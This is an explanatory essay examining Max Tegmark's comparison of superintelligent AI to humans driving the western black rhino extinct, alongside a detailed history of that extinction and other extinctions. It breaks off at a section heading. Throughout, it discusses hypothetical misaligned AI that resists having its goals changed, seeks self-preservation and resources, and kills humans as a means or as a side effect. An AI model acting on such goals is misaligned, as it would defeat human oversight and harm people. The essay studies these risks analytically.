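# Max Tegmark's comparison of AI risk to the extinction of the West African black rhino

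## What did Tegmark say about the black rhino, and where?

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who researches artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In a 2018 talk and a 2023 essay, he compared humans facing a very capable AI to the West African black rhino facing humans. The West African, or western, black rhino (*Diceros bicornis longipes*) was a subspecies of the black rhino that conservationists declared extinct in 2011 after decades of poaching for its horn. Tegmark argues that people wiped it out because they were more capable than the rhino and wanted things that were incompatible with its survival, not because they hated it. He thinks an AI could destroy humanity in the same way.

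Some terms in the comparison have specific meanings. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, a book about the future of life with AI, defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, whether good or bad. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what humans want. Having a goal in this sense does not imply having feelings or consciousness. A heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target because that is the simplest way to explain how it flies. Tegmark remarks that someone chased by such a missile would probably not be reassured by the claim that machines can't have goals.

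### The two rhino passages

Tegmark gave the talk at the TED conference in Vancouver, held on 10–14 April 2018 according to a photo caption in Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024). The transcript in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* shows that he spends perhaps half a minute of the talk's roughly seventeen minutes on the rhino. He organised the talk around a comparison with rocketry, where engineers have to make a rocket powerful, steer it, and decide where it should go, and he mentions the rhino in the part on steering.

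Tegmark brought up the rhino while arguing for AI safety research. He asked the audience whose computer had ever crashed (nearly everyone's had), then argued that we can't accept buggy, hackable machines once AI runs more of the world's infrastructure. He also wanted safety research to cover "value alignment", which means giving AI goals that match ours, because he saw the real threat from AGI as competence, not the malice of Hollywood films. As an example, he said humans had driven the rhino extinct because "we were smarter than them and our goals weren't aligned with theirs", not because we were "a bunch of evil rhinoceros haters". AGI is by definition smarter than us, he said, so to avoid the rhinos' fate we must work out how to make machines understand, adopt and retain our goals.

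This contains a small slip, because Tegmark had defined AGI a few minutes earlier as AI that matches human intelligence at all tasks, and a machine that matches us is not by definition smarter than us. He supplied the missing step elsewhere in the talk, where he said that once AI reaches the human level, AI systems rather than people will do most further AI research. Progress could then speed up greatly and leave human intelligence far behind, a possibility he called controversial. The rhino comparison is therefore about superintelligence, although his sentence about the rhino mentions only AGI.

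The year before, in *Friendly AI* (2017), an excerpt from the seventh chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark had explained the demand that machines understand, adopt and retain our goals. To understand what people want, a machine has to go beyond what they say. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Watching people helps, but the same action can have many explanations. An AI that sees a firefighter carry a baby out of a burning house could infer that the firefighter values the child's life, or that the firefighter was cold.

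An AI could also understand a goal without adopting it, just as most people know what their least favourite politicians want but do not want it themselves. Tegmark adds that there may be little time to give an AI human goals. At first it is too limited to understand them, and later it may be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing the goals it has. If its intelligence grows quickly, the period in between could last days or hours.

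On retaining goals, Tegmark asked the reader to imagine being a robot built by ants, much smarter than the ants but sharing their wish for bigger anthills. He doubted that such a robot would keep improving anthills for the rest of its existence, and he considered none of the three problems solved.

The second passage comes from *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), an essay TIME published on 25 April 2023. *Don't Look Up* is a film about scientists whose workable plan for deflecting a comet loses out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and political expediency. Tegmark compares superintelligence to the comet, which he calls an asteroid, and goes through the reasons people give for not worrying about superintelligence. He brings up the rhino in reply to those who say we will be fine even if the asteroid hits us.

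Much of the wording repeats the talk, including the claim that if superintelligence drives humanity extinct, it will probably be because it became competent with goals misaligned with ours, not because it became evil or conscious. The new part describes what humans wanted, saying they had "different goals for how to use their habitats and horns." This covers both poachers, who kill rhinos on purpose for their horns, and people who clear land for farming, who may kill rhinos without meaning to.

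When Tegmark turns to AI, he mostly has unintended extinction in mind. He suggests that a superintelligence might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, but thinks it much more likely that humans would die as a "banal side effect" of something they could not foresee, just as the rhinos could not foresee what would happen to them. He makes similar comparisons with other animals, saying that an orangutan whose rainforest is being logged would take little comfort from hearing that more intelligent beings are automatically kinder.

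Tegmark also used the example for different purposes in the two texts. In the Vancouver talk, which looked forward to an "age of amazement", he gave it as a reason to do research. By 2023 he judged that researchers had failed to produce a trustworthy plan for aligning superintelligence and that the power of AI was growing faster than the knowledge of how to align it. His essay defends a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

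### Ants, elephants and horses

*Life 3.0* uses other animals to make this point. The rhino is easy to misattribute to the book, which came out the year before the talk and contains much of the same argument.

The oldest of them, the ant, appears in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, an October 2015 interview in Scientific American. Tegmark asked the journalist David Pogue whether he would stamp on an ant on the pavement for kicks, and Pogue said no. Tegmark then put him in charge of a hypothetical hydroelectric plant that would bring green energy to a large region, with an anthill in the middle of the flood zone. Tegmark said it was too bad for the ants, because "your goals weren't aligned with the goals of the ants" and Pogue was more powerful than they were. The sentence in the TED talk is nearly the same, with "smarter" in place of "more powerful" and rhinos in place of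 ants.

Stephen Hawking gave the same example in almost identical words, including the anthill and the hydroelectric project, when he answered Reddit users' questions that same month. The idea behind it was common among people who worked on the subject. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers on the debate about superintelligence, Eden (2016) found that nearly all serious accounts of the danger attribute it to indifference rather than to a robot uprising like those in films. Indifference here means giving another's welfare no weight, or too little to change what one does.

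The dam and the anthill return in chapters 1 and 7 of *Life 3.0*. Chapter 5 has a longer scene with elephants, as part of a scenario called "Conquerors" in which one or more AIs kill all humans. Tegmark imagines a group of elephants 100,000 years ago wondering whether the newly evolved humans might one day wipe them out. The elephants see no reason for it, because they pose no threat. They do not realize that people will carve their tusks into status symbols, even when plastic would be cheaper and work better. They also cannot see how such small, weak creatures would manage it, because they cannot imagine bullets, poisoned water or the removal of their habitat. The lesson is that the weaker side may be unable to guess either the motive or the method.

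Elephants are the animals in these passages most similar to the rhino, because they are also large mammals with body parts people will pay for. Tegmark says humans have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct and killed the vast majority of the other three.

Switching from ants to the rhino matters for the argument. The anthill is a thought experiment in which readers imagine making a choice, so nobody needs to check whether the dam exists, and the ants in one anthill are not a species. The rhino's extinction is a real event, with a date, a place and people who did the killing. That makes it a better illustration, but it also commits Tegmark to historical claims that could be wrong.

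Tegmark was still using animal comparisons in 2026. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of 25 October whose title means roughly "Superintelligent AI may become a new species", summarises an interview he gave to the science communicator Brian Keating. According to the report, Tegmark said that people keep horses because they find them useful or simply like them, and destroy ants that get in the way. He asked what would happen if superintelligent robots ran the Earth and decided to cover California with data centres. He said the robots would want to demolish houses, the residents would try to stop them, and the robots might then see the residents as an obstacle and justify further action as self-defence.

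Here too, the conflict starts with incompatible goals, and the robots need no prior wish to exterminate anyone. But the robots in this story know that people are in the way and act against them, so the harm is more than a banal side effect. The horse also differs from the rhino because it survived the arrival of a more capable species, and neither rhino passage includes that possibility.

### The argument in four premises

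Tegmark never lays out his reasoning step by step. The two rhino passages rest on something like the following.

1. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct.
2. Superior ability and conflicting goals were enough for this, without hatred.
3. A superintelligence would surpass humans as humans surpass rhinos.
4. The goals of a superintelligence would conflict with ours unless somebody aligned them.

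The first two premises are about the past, and evidence about the rhino can confirm or refute them. The other two are about machines that nobody had built when Tegmark wrote, so they need separate support, which he gives without relying on the rhino or any other animal. In the TIME essay, he supports (3) with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would then far exceed human intelligence. For (4), he argues that an AI with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with nearly everything else.

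How much of this argument one has to accept depends on the conclusion. A weak conclusion is that AI could destroy humanity without malice, that is, without wanting to harm us for its own sake. This rests mainly on premises (1) and (2). If one species has destroyed another without hating it, then destruction doesn't require hatred, and it is a mistake to dismiss the danger merely because machines do not hate. For premises (3) and (4), it is enough that people might build a superintelligence and might fail to give it goals compatible with ours.

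The strong conclusion is that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its goals were aligned with ours. This requires (3) and (4) to be probable. It also requires more than (2), because ability and conflicting goals being enough in one case does not show that they usually are. *Life 3.0* itself describes other outcomes. "Conquerors" is one of twelve scenarios in its fifth chapter, and in another an AI keeps some humans around much as zoos keep pandas. A reader can accept everything Tegmark says about the rhino and still reject the strong conclusion. The argument about resources could also convince someone of that conclusion without the rhino example.

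Tegmark explains why a superintelligence might drive humanity extinct, and he also argues that this is likely. He was fairly cautious in the TED talk, where he said that arriving at AGI unprepared would probably be the biggest mistake in human history and listed "maybe even human extinction" last among the possible consequences. He is firmer in the excerpt from chapter 7, where he says things are "likely to end badly for us" unless we take great care over a superintelligence's goals. In the TIME essay he moves from the first claim to the second within a few sentences. He begins with why humanity would die out if superintelligence killed it, which doesn't address how likely that is, and then gives the rhino example. The next sentence opens with "In the same way" and describes what a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would want. From there he treats extinction as something to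 expect. The rhino supports his explanation of why humanity would die out. His expectation that it will happen rests on the claim about open-ended goals, which "in the same way" makes sound like a further lesson from the rhino.

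## How did the western black rhino die out?

Tegmark's first premise, that humans drove the West African black rhino to extinction, is well supported. Poachers seeking its horns almost certainly killed the last animals. The evidence about habitat, which Tegmark also mentions, is more mixed.

Black rhinos have two horns and eat leaves and shoots. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, recognises four subspecies. The western one lived in what are now Cameroon, Chad, the Central African Republic, Sudan and South Sudan, according to John Platt's 2013 Scientific American article *How the Western Black Rhino Went Extinct*. The species survives through the other three subspecies, the eastern, south-central and south-western.

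For *Extinctions, genetic erosion and conservation options for the black rhinoceros (Diceros bicornis)* (2017), Moodley, Russo and colleagues sequenced mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit only from their mothers, from 402 black rhinos, including 187 museum specimens from the 19th and 20th centuries. They found 64 variants but detected only 20 of them in living populations, a loss of 69%. The most distinct lineage, found only in Nigeria and Cameroon, west of the Shari and Logone rivers, is extinct.

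A different lineage lived east of those rivers, from Chad to southern Kenya. Strictly, the name *longipes* belongs to this eastern lineage, because it is tied to Mogrum, on the east bank of the Shari in Chad. A handful of rhinos in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve still carry this lineage. On this evidence, *longipes* may not be quite extinct, but the rhinos that died out in Cameroon were more distinct than anyone had realised.

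That result rests on mitochondrial DNA alone, because the team could not distinguish the Cameroonian lineage using nuclear markers. Ferreira, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues (2025) accept that genetic evidence now points to at least nine historical populations. Their report for the international convention on wildlife trade, *African and Asian Rhinoceroses*, still uses the old subspecies for its counts and lists the western one as extinct.

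### A century of decline

Hunters nearly wiped out the subspecies long before modern poaching. *Probable extinction of the western black rhino, Diceros bicornis longipes* (Lagrot, Lagrot and Bour, 2007) reports that it was already on the verge of extinction in central Africa around 1930 because people had hunted it heavily for its horns. Scientific American puts more weight on sport hunting in those decades. The French colonial administration then introduced protections, and the population quickly but only partly recovered.

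Poaching later overwhelmed black rhinos across the continent. According to the International Rhino Foundation's *2025 State of the Rhino* (2025), there were as many as 100,000 in 1960, about 65,000 in 1970 and roughly 2,300 by the mid-1990s. By 1980 the western subspecies was down to about 110 animals in Cameroon and 25 in Chad. The Chadian rhinos were gone within about ten years, and there have been no reliable reports from the Central African Republic since the mid-1980s, which left northern Cameroon with the last known population.

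| Year | Western black rhinos in Cameroon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 110 | Scientific American |
| 1991 | about 50 | Scientific American |
| 1992 | about 35 | Scientific American |
| 1997 | 10 to 18 | Lagrot and colleagues |
| 2001 | 5 confirmed, 3 unconfirmed | Lagrot and colleagues |
| 2006 | none found | Lagrot and colleagues |

These estimates are rough, but they all show the same trend. The total number of black rhinos began to recover after the mid-1990s, while the number in Cameroon kept falling.

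### Who wanted the horn, and why protection failed

Most of the horn went into traditional Chinese medicine as a powder for treating fevers and other complaints. Scientific American traces the surge in demand to the early 1950s, when Mao Zedong promoted traditional medicine as a way to unify China. A smaller share of the horn went to the Middle East for the handles of ceremonial daggers. Champkin's *The Western Black Rhino goes extinct* also mentions the horn's reputation in Asia as an aphrodisiac.

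There is no scientific evidence that horn reduces fever. The market has changed since the western black rhino disappeared. The International Rhino Foundation finds that the largest demand today is for carvings and trinkets such as cups, bracelets and pendants, mainly in China and Vietnam. The belief that horn cures cancer is fairly recent, so it probably contributed little to the subspecies' extinction in Cameroon.

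Less is known about the people who did the shooting. Lagrot and colleagues kept hearing about rhino carcasses but never saw one. Their informants always changed their minds before leading them there, and seemed frightened or threatened by other villagers.

The rhinos had considerable legal protection, since most of their last range lay within three national parks (Faro, Benoué and Bouba Ndjida) or in trophy-hunting concessions. But poaching was worse in the parks. The same team counted snares, poachers' camps, poisoned waterholes and other signs of poaching, and found 0.14 per kilometre walked in Faro and Bouba Ndjida, against 0.063 in the concessions. Only 18 patrols produced good enough data for this calculation, and by then the rhinos were probably gone, so the figures are a rough guide to how badly the parks were guarded. The concessions may have had less poaching because professional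 hunting guides spent several months of each year there and had a business interest in keeping poachers out.

Poachers killed a female called Sopen in 1996, even though conservationists had implanted a transmitter in her. Lagrot and colleagues blame a lack of law enforcement and political will. Scientific American adds that corruption, civil unrest and a currency devaluation in Cameroon made an expensive rescue even harder.

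### Why the last ten could not recover

By 1997, ending poaching would probably no longer have saved the western black rhino. About ten remained across 25,000 square kilometres, an area a little smaller than Belgium. Four of them lived fairly close together. Scientific American reports that the other six lived alone, on average 60 kilometres apart, with little chance of finding a mate.

Rhinos also breed slowly. Ferreira and colleagues assume that a cow has her first calf at nearly seven years old and then one every two and a half years. They also assume that a black rhino population with unlimited resources grows by 8% a year. Ten rhinos would take about nine years to become twenty at that rate, and isolated animals would not breed at all.

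Someone would therefore have had to catch the survivors and bring them together. According to a 1999 action plan for African rhinos, the subspecies seemed doomed if the animals stayed apart, but gathering them in one place would probably have made them easier to poach under the conditions of the time. A fenced sanctuary for 20 rhinos would have had to cover 400 square kilometres. Officials gave up on a recovery plan after the 2001 survey confirmed only five animals. Lagrot and colleagues considered five the smallest viable number, provided the animals were unrelated and included at least three females and one male.

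### How much did habitat loss matter?

Tegmark's point about habitats is partly right for the 20th century as a whole. Farmers cleared rhino habitat for fields and settlements and treated large plant-eaters as pests. Clearing land probably helped shrink the rhino's range and break up its population, though the accounts of the decline don't include an estimate of how much it contributed.

Habitat loss does not seem to explain why the last rhinos died out. Lagrot and colleagues judged the areas they patrolled in 2006 to be "favourable to very favourable" habitat, and in 1997 the surviving rhinos had occupied only about 13% of a 25,000-square-kilometre area. Scientific American, however, describes northern Cameroon as poorly suited to rhinos, with very little food.

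The Lagrot team's judgement deserves some trust because the team had walked the ground, but the disagreement matters less than it seems. If 20 rhinos need 400 square kilometres, or 20 each, the whole area could have held 1,250, and about 300 even if three quarters of it was useless to them. Only about ten were left, so lack of space was not holding the population down, and of the two things Tegmark names, the horn mattered at the end.

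### The 2006 survey

The survey that settled whether any western black rhinos survived began as a check on a surprisingly high estimate. In August 2004 Symbiose, a conservation group that Paul Bour had co-founded, estimated from tracks that 31 were still alive. Several IUCN rhino specialists doubted it. Isabelle and Jean-François Lagrot, both veterinarians, visited early in 2005 to photograph the animals but came back without any photographs.

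They returned for the dry season, from 25 January to 8 June 2006. They and Symbiose's teams made more than 46 patrols and covered over 2,500 kilometres between Faro National Park in the west and Bouba Ndjida in the east. They looked for footprints, dung and browsed plants, starting with the most promising sites.

They also brought in Jackson Kamwi, an experienced tracker from Zimbabwe, who was suspicious from his first trip. There was no dung or sign of browsing near the tracks that local trackers showed him. The front and rear footprints were similar, and the dust lay in front of each print instead of behind it. After Kamwi gave the staff a training course, the tracks suddenly became almost perfect. On his eleventh and last trip, one of the teams was tricked into admitting that it had made the prints with pieces of wood or stones. Real tracks had become scarce, and the trackers were afraid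 of losing their jobs.

The 2004 estimate was therefore worthless, and nobody established how many years the faking had gone on. Any other report from those trackers that relied on footprints alone is also suspect. The paper is more credible because Bour put his name to a finding that discredited his own organisation's work.

The leaders fired five trackers and started again with stricter rules for recording evidence. Teams revisited every available location where earlier surveys had recorded signs of rhinos, and found nothing. Of the 27 trophy-hunting guides in the region, 22 answered a questionnaire, and none believed any rhinos survived in their zones. The managers of Bouba Ndjida and Benoué National Parks thought they probably still had some, but a separate survey of Benoué in May 2006 found no sign of them. Another 23 patrols, through the end of the year, also found nothing.

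Lagrot and colleagues concluded that the subspecies was "in all likelihood extinct". The evidence does not strictly prove this, because the teams could not search the whole range, and one hunting guide who knew rhinos from southern Africa reported tracks that nobody could confirm. But the teams had covered all the best areas, and poaching was so heavy that a few overlooked animals would have had little chance of surviving.

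### Why the declaration came in 2011

After the survey, IUCN's African rhino specialists changed their own classification to "probably extinct". The Red List changed later because, as Dean (2011) explains in *Latest version of the IUCN Red List declares Western black rhino extinct*, IUCN waits five years before changing a status in case new information emerges. Dean, who directed the charity Save the Rhino International, had heard the survey's result at a specialists' meeting in 2006 and called the Red List announcement "old news".

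The delay is a reasonable precaution, because one survey might miss a small group in an inaccessible area. But as Champkin points out, the group's survival becomes less likely the longer nobody sees it. IUCN declared the rhino extinct on 10 November 2011. Two years later CNN republished its old story with a new date, and many other outlets reported the extinction as if it had just happened.

Accounts of the last sighting differ more, partly because they count different things:

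- The hunting guides' last reported sighting was at the end of 1998.
- A date of 2000 is too early if the 2001 survey was right, because that survey confirmed five living animals. Scientific American treats it as the last time that scientists or conservationists saw any.
- Save the Rhino's *Western black rhino declared extinct in 2011* gives 2003 for the last reported sightings. This fits what people told the Lagrot team, that a very small breeding population had lasted until an irreversible decline that year. The team thought poachers killed the remaining animals in the years that followed.
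- The International Rhino Foundation gives 2006 for the last evidence of the rhino's existence. That was the year of the survey, which found no reliable evidence at all, so the date probably confuses the last search with the last sighting.

Some western black rhinos were alive in 2001, but they had probably all died by the end of 2006.

### The rhinos that people saved

Other rhinos faced the same demand for horn and survived. The world's white rhino population grew from fewer than 100 around 1900 to more than 21,000 by 2012, nearly all of them from the southern subspecies. Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park in South Africa contributed to this recovery through its "Operation Rhino", which moved animals out of the park in the 1960s to start new populations elsewhere in Africa (Ncube, 2026, *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection, says expert*).

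Zimbabwe, the closest contrast with Cameroon, used a similar method for its black rhinos. Moodley and colleagues recount that the authorities realised they could not protect the last 300 black rhinos in the Zambezi Valley from poachers crossing the border. In the 1990s they moved the survivors to places that were easier to defend, and the population grew fast. Cameroon's rhinos also needed to be moved, but there were already far fewer of them, and the government did not act.

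Ferreira and colleagues counted 6,788 black rhinos in Africa at the end of 2024, almost three times as many as in the mid-1990s. Of these, 2,720 were south-central, 2,597 south-western and 1,471 eastern black rhinos. They also counted 15,752 white rhinos, including the last two northern white rhinos, both females that cannot reproduce. The white rhino total had fallen by 11.2% in a year, which they attribute to causes including poaching, missing survey updates and possible overcounting in the past.

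South Africa, home to most of the world's rhinos, had at least 12,531 white and 2,565 black rhinos at the end of 2025, 4.9% more in total than a year earlier (Bega, 2026, *SA's rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025*). Poachers killed 230 rhinos there in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 248 in the same months of 2025.

Ferreira and colleagues cite an estimate that without conservation, as few as 296 black rhinos might have been left in 2022, when the actual number was about 6,500. The population could fall to 3,354 by 2032 if protection stopped, or rise to 8,943 if it continued. These projections depend on assumptions about poaching and breeding.

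Conservationists have begun returning black rhinos to part of the western subspecies' old range. Chad received six south-central black rhinos from South Africa in 2018, but four died within a year, probably because they could not get adequate nutrition. Chad later received five eastern black rhinos. Poachers killed two female rhinos there in March 2025.

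## Was the extinction a case of indifference?

Tegmark's second premise is that superior ability and conflicting goals were enough to wipe out the rhino, without hatred. He is right that hatred wasn't the cause. The poachers who killed the last western black rhinos wanted horn, and nothing in the accounts of the decline suggests that they hated the animal. His claim that ability and conflicting goals were enough is harder to defend, because other rhinos survived the same demand for horn where people protected them.

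### Means and side effects

Malice (wanting harm for its own sake) and indifference (giving another's welfare too little weight to matter) are attitudes. The terms "means" and "side effect" describe how a death relates to the killer's goal. Someone who kills as a means kills deliberately to get something the death provides, and need not hate the victim. Someone who kills as a side effect causes death while pursuing a goal that the death does not serve.

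The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the difference with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. If no civilians had been there, the terror bomber's raid would have been pointless, while the tactical bomber's would have gone just as well. Neither pilot has to hate anyone. Even someone who harms as a means may regret it, as a surgeon may regret amputating a leg to save a life.

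A poacher might object that he wants only the horn and not the rhino's death, since people can sedate a rhino and saw off its horn. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, where a harm is so bound up with someone's means that it is hard to say whether he intends it. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) avoids the problem by asking whether someone deliberately involves the victim to gain something from that involvement. A person who does so presumes that the victim is "available for one's purposes", even if the harm itself is useless to him. A poacher who shoots a rhino for its horn clearly does this, so it makes sense to count the killing as a means.

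A poacher who kills a rhino and a builder who floods an anthill can both be indifferent, since neither gives any weight to the welfare of the animals they kill. But only the poacher has a use for the animals.

### The thylacine, the sparrow and the rhino

The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped marsupial predator whose extinction comes closer to malice than the rhino's. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine*, settlers hated and feared it and blamed it for killing sheep, although feral dogs and mismanagement caused most of the losses. Farm owners were pooling money for bounties by 1830. The Tasmanian government added its own in 1888, at £1 per adult and 10 shillings per juvenile, and had paid more than 2,180 bounties by 1909. Perhaps 5,000 thylacines lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. The last known one died in a Hobart zoo in 1936, 59 days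 after the species gained legal protection.

People wanted the thylacine gone. Hatred probably played a part, because it is easier to blame a hated animal for losses that dogs caused. But the settlers also killed thylacines deliberately to remove an obstacle. Tourism Tasmania's *Tasmanian tiger* describes a petition from the Buckland and Spring Bay Tiger and Eagle Extermination Society, which told the government that its members could not farm because of thylacines. The robots in Tegmark's 2026 interview similarly come to see the residents of California as being in the way.

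Even so, part of the thylacine's decline may have been a side effect of sheep farming. In *No need for disease* (2013), Prowse, Johnson and colleagues simulated the extinction to test a claim that an unknown disease must have contributed. A model of thylacines alone reproduced the extinction only if the team assumed heavy hunting, a small starting population or slow population growth. A larger model also included the thylacine's prey, which declined mainly because introduced sheep competed with them. This model readily reproduced the extinction without disease. The simulation can't prove that this happened, but it makes it plausible that sheep farming harmed thylacines in a way no farmer intended.

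The dusky seaside sparrow, a small songbird of the Florida marshes, died out largely because people were fighting mosquitoes. Environmental History Now's *When Extinction Came to Disney World* (2023) recounts how NASA began buying land on Merritt Island in 1960 and found the mosquitoes crippling, with 500 or more landings a minute. NASA and the local government sprayed the marshes with DDT. Ecologists thought the insecticide had contributed to a 70% fall in the island's sparrows. When the mosquitoes became resistant, the authorities built dikes and flooded the marshes to cover the moist ground where mosquitoes lay their eggs.

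The water also covered the sparrows' nesting grounds. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Dusky Seaside Sparrow* adds that highway construction later drained the bird's other marshes, along the St. Johns River. By 1979 only six known birds were left, all male, and the last died in captivity on 17 June 1987.

Nobody gained anything from the sparrows' deaths, and the work would have gone ahead in the same way if no sparrows had lived there. The federal government listed the bird as endangered in 1966, and a photograph published by Environmental History Now shows a newly built dike in 1973, so ignorance doesn't explain the deaths either. They are a real example of the kind of side effect Tegmark describes with his flooded anthill.

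Sport hunters and farmers also killed western black rhinos, but poaching for the horn trade caused most of the decline and killed the last animals, so the killing was mostly a means of getting horn. The extinction is a good model for an AI that kills people to get something they have or are made of.

The extinction is a poorer model for the "banal side effect" that Tegmark thinks much more likely. Other prominent writers on the danger also expect this kind of outcome. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a smarter-than-human AI would most likely wipe out humanity while consuming the Earth for resources. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect."

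The distinction affects who survives. Poachers search for rhinos, so the last ones were not safe even when they lived 60 kilometres apart. Mosquito control killed sparrows only where it took place, and the birds along the St. Johns River survived until people wanted to change those marshes too.

### Who were "we"?

Tegmark writes that "we humans" drove the rhino extinct, but most humans had no part in it. A fairly small number of poachers, traders and buyers wanted its horn, and some people spent years trying to save the animal.

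The word "we" fits the other two extinctions better. Tasmania's parliament approved the thylacine bounty, although only by a single vote, according to Tourism Tasmania, and public authorities flooded the sparrow's marshes. By contrast, poachers killed the rhino in violation of the legal protection Cameroon's government had given it.

The extinction did not serve even the people who wanted horn, because an extinct animal supplies none. A single owner of all the rhinos would have had a reason to keep a breeding herd, but competing poachers had little reason to spare a rhino that someone else could shoot. This looks more like a failure to restrain a few people than like one species' goals prevailing over another's.

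Tegmark could reply that the distinction would make no difference to the rhino, and that the failure to restrain the poachers was itself indifference. Many people would have preferred the western black rhino to survive, but governments and donors did not care enough to pay for adequate protection in time. Scientific American calls the extinction a story of "greed, indifference, hope and despair", where "greed" fits the horn trade and "indifference" fits the lack of protection.

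This reply keeps the claim that the extinction needed no malice, but it changes the premise. Only a minority had goals that conflicted with the rhino's survival, and those goals prevailed because everyone else did too little.

### "Because we were smarter"

Humans were smarter than rhinos thousands of years before the collapse, yet an estimated one million black rhinos were still alive at the beginning of the 20th century, according to Scientific American. Greater human intelligence alone therefore can't explain why the population collapsed when it did.

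Guns, vehicles and distant buyers explain the timing better. *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals* finds that people have hunted wild animals for food for millennia, often with severe effects. Hunting became unsustainable more quickly as human populations grew, the meat trade became commercial, and hunters adopted firearms and motor transport. The paper is about hunting for meat, but the horn trade also gave people with modern weapons a reason to kill far more animals than they could use themselves.

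Tegmark has a good answer to this, because he doesn't think of intelligence as brain size alone. In the TIME essay, while discussing how AI might improve itself, he says that humans increased their capacity to process information by inventing printing, universities, computers and tech companies, not by growing bigger brains. By the same reasoning, rifles and world markets are products of human intelligence.

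Evidence from before guns also supports him. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that the largest animals consistently disappear after humans arrive or occupy an area more intensively. In *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012) found that many bird extinctions came within a century of colonisation by technologically advanced people.

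Weak enforcement is harder to count as a product of intelligence. Zimbabwe faced the same horn market and saved its black rhinos by moving them. Human intelligence made the extinction possible but also produced the methods that saved other rhinos. Superior ability and conflicting goals were therefore enough to cause extinction only where nobody with the power to stop the killing did so.

The immediate killer doesn't have to be clever, either. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, describe the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail that people released on Pacific islands to control another invasive snail. The wolfsnail wiped out 51 species of native snail in less than ten years. Humans planned the release and transported the snails, but the wolfsnail succeeded because it was a new predator, not because it was smarter than its prey.

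### Have humans killed off 83% of wild mammals?

After the rhino example, Tegmark claims that humans have so far killed off 83% of wild mammals. He links to a Guardian article on *The biomass distribution on Earth*, in which Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) measured the mass of living things by the carbon they contain. They estimate that wild land mammals fell from about 20 million tonnes of carbon to 3 million, and marine mammals from about 20 million to 4 million. The combined total fell by a factor of about six, or 83%.

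The figure therefore measures total weight and does not mean that 83% of species are extinct. A species can lose most of its biomass and still survive, as the black rhino has. We also can't infer from it how many individual animals disappeared, because one whale weighs as much as an enormous number of mice.

The study's starting point for land mammals is also earlier than many readers will assume, before a wave of extinctions that began about 50,000 years ago. Humans contributed to that wave, in which about half of all land mammal species weighing over 40 kilograms died out. *Plants rule* (2018), a summary from the Weizmann Institute, where Milo works, instead dates the fall from "the dawn of civilization". Bar-On and colleagues call their estimates for vertebrates before human influence "only a crude first step".

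The loss is still enormous, and it shows that the rhino's decline was not isolated. But it gives less support to the idea of extinction as a side effect, because much of the decline at sea came from whaling, which also killed animals as a means to an end.

### How common are side-effect extinctions?

Side effects have probably caused more extinctions than deliberate killing, but the records don't allow an exact count. Peh and Bird examined 981 Red List species that are extinct or survive only in captivity. They attribute 9% of the losses to invasive species alone, and another 26% to several causes that included, or may have included, invasive species. The most common of the other causes was a category that covers both hunting and logging, which makes the count difficult because hunters kill animals on purpose and loggers usually do not. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives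 a similar overall share, listing invasive species as one cause of 261 out of 782 animal extinctions, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture.

Birds have the best extinction records. Szabo and colleagues found that invasive species contributed to 58% of bird species extinctions since 1500 and hunting to 52%, with many species suffering from both. Among subspecies, hunting contributed to only 19% of extinctions and agriculture to 32%. On continents, the main cause was habitat loss and damage from agriculture. If mammals follow a similar pattern, the western black rhino is unusual, as a mainland subspecies that people hunted to extinction.

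Even so, using animals is extremely common. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* finds that people use 14,663 of the 46,755 vertebrate species it examined, or 31%, and kill animals from about 55% of those species for food.

A growing share of extinctions have been side effects of human activity rather than results of overharvesting. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes a study by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 plant and animal extinctions over the past 500 years. Invasive species were the most frequent cause on islands, and habitat loss was the most important on continents. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) adds that the study found extinctions from overharvesting and invasive species declined over time, while those from habitat loss increased.

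Not all of these side effects are cases of indifference. Sailors whose ships brought rats to an island may not have known that the rats would wipe out its birds. Someone who clears a forest today is much more likely to know that animals live there.

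## Does the comparison carry over to AI?

Tegmark's last two premises are that a superintelligence would surpass humans as humans surpass rhinos (3), and that its goals would conflict with ours unless somebody aligned them (4). Progress in AI has made (3) easier to believe than when he wrote, although nobody has built a superintelligence. Premise (4) is harder to judge. There are good reasons to expect some conflict, but less reason to be confident that it would end in extinction.

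### How far ahead could AI get?

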